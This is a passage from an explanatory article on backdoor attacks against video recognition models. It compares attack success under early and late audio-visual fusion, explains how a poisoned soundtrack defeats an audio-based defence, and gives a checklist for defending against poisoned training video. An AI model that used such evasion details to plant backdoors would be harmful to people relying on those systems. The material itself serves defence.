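| Early fusion | 98.2–99.8% | 86.1–87.5% |
| Late fusion | 63.4–75.1% | 77.3–79.8% |

With late fusion, the sound network can override a backdoored picture network, but it does so only about a third of the time or less, probably because its accuracy on its own is just 49.2%. Late fusion also slightly reduces accuracy when both networks are clean, to 80.3% from the 81.4% of the picture network alone.

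Hammoud and colleagues suggest that a customer could pay a contractor to train the expensive picture network and train the sound network in-house. This helps only if the sound is trustworthy. When both the picture and the sound had triggers, the attack success rate was above 99%, so a supplier who provides complete video files could defeat the defence by altering the soundtrack too. The defence is also useless for silent footage or for actions that sound alike.

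### What to do with untrusted video

For someone who has to train on video from outside, the following order puts cheap measures with few side effects first.

1. Set aside a collection of trustworthy videos and keep it out of training. Without it, the owner can't measure what any defence costs in accuracy, and most of the methods above need some clean data.
2. Check the labels, starting with videos that a model trained on trusted data would label differently. This addresses dirty-label attacks, including those that leave the videos untouched. People who inspect videos should watch them at full frame rate, because a square on ten frames is easy to miss in a few still pictures.
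3. Convert every file to one frame rate and resolution and recompress it. Do this once before training, and do the same to videos submitted later. It removes some faint triggers and costs little accuracy if the quality stays reasonable.
4. Train with random starting frames, strides and crops, and try CutMix. Keep whatever the model tolerates without a clear loss of accuracy on the trusted videos.
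5. Test the finished model with triggers of the owner's own making, under several pipelines. Run Neural Cleanse if the number of classes makes it affordable. A normal result is weak evidence of safety, because the faint ripples also produced one.
6. Compare differently sampled clips once the system is in use, if it already processes several clips per video and staff have time to review the flagged ones. If trustworthy sound is available, a separate sound network provides another check.
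7. Leave out the untrusted videos if one successful attack would be unacceptable, as in a face login system. A smaller model trained on trusted data may be less accurate, but the owner can measure that loss, whereas a hidden backdoor may remain unknown until someone uses it.
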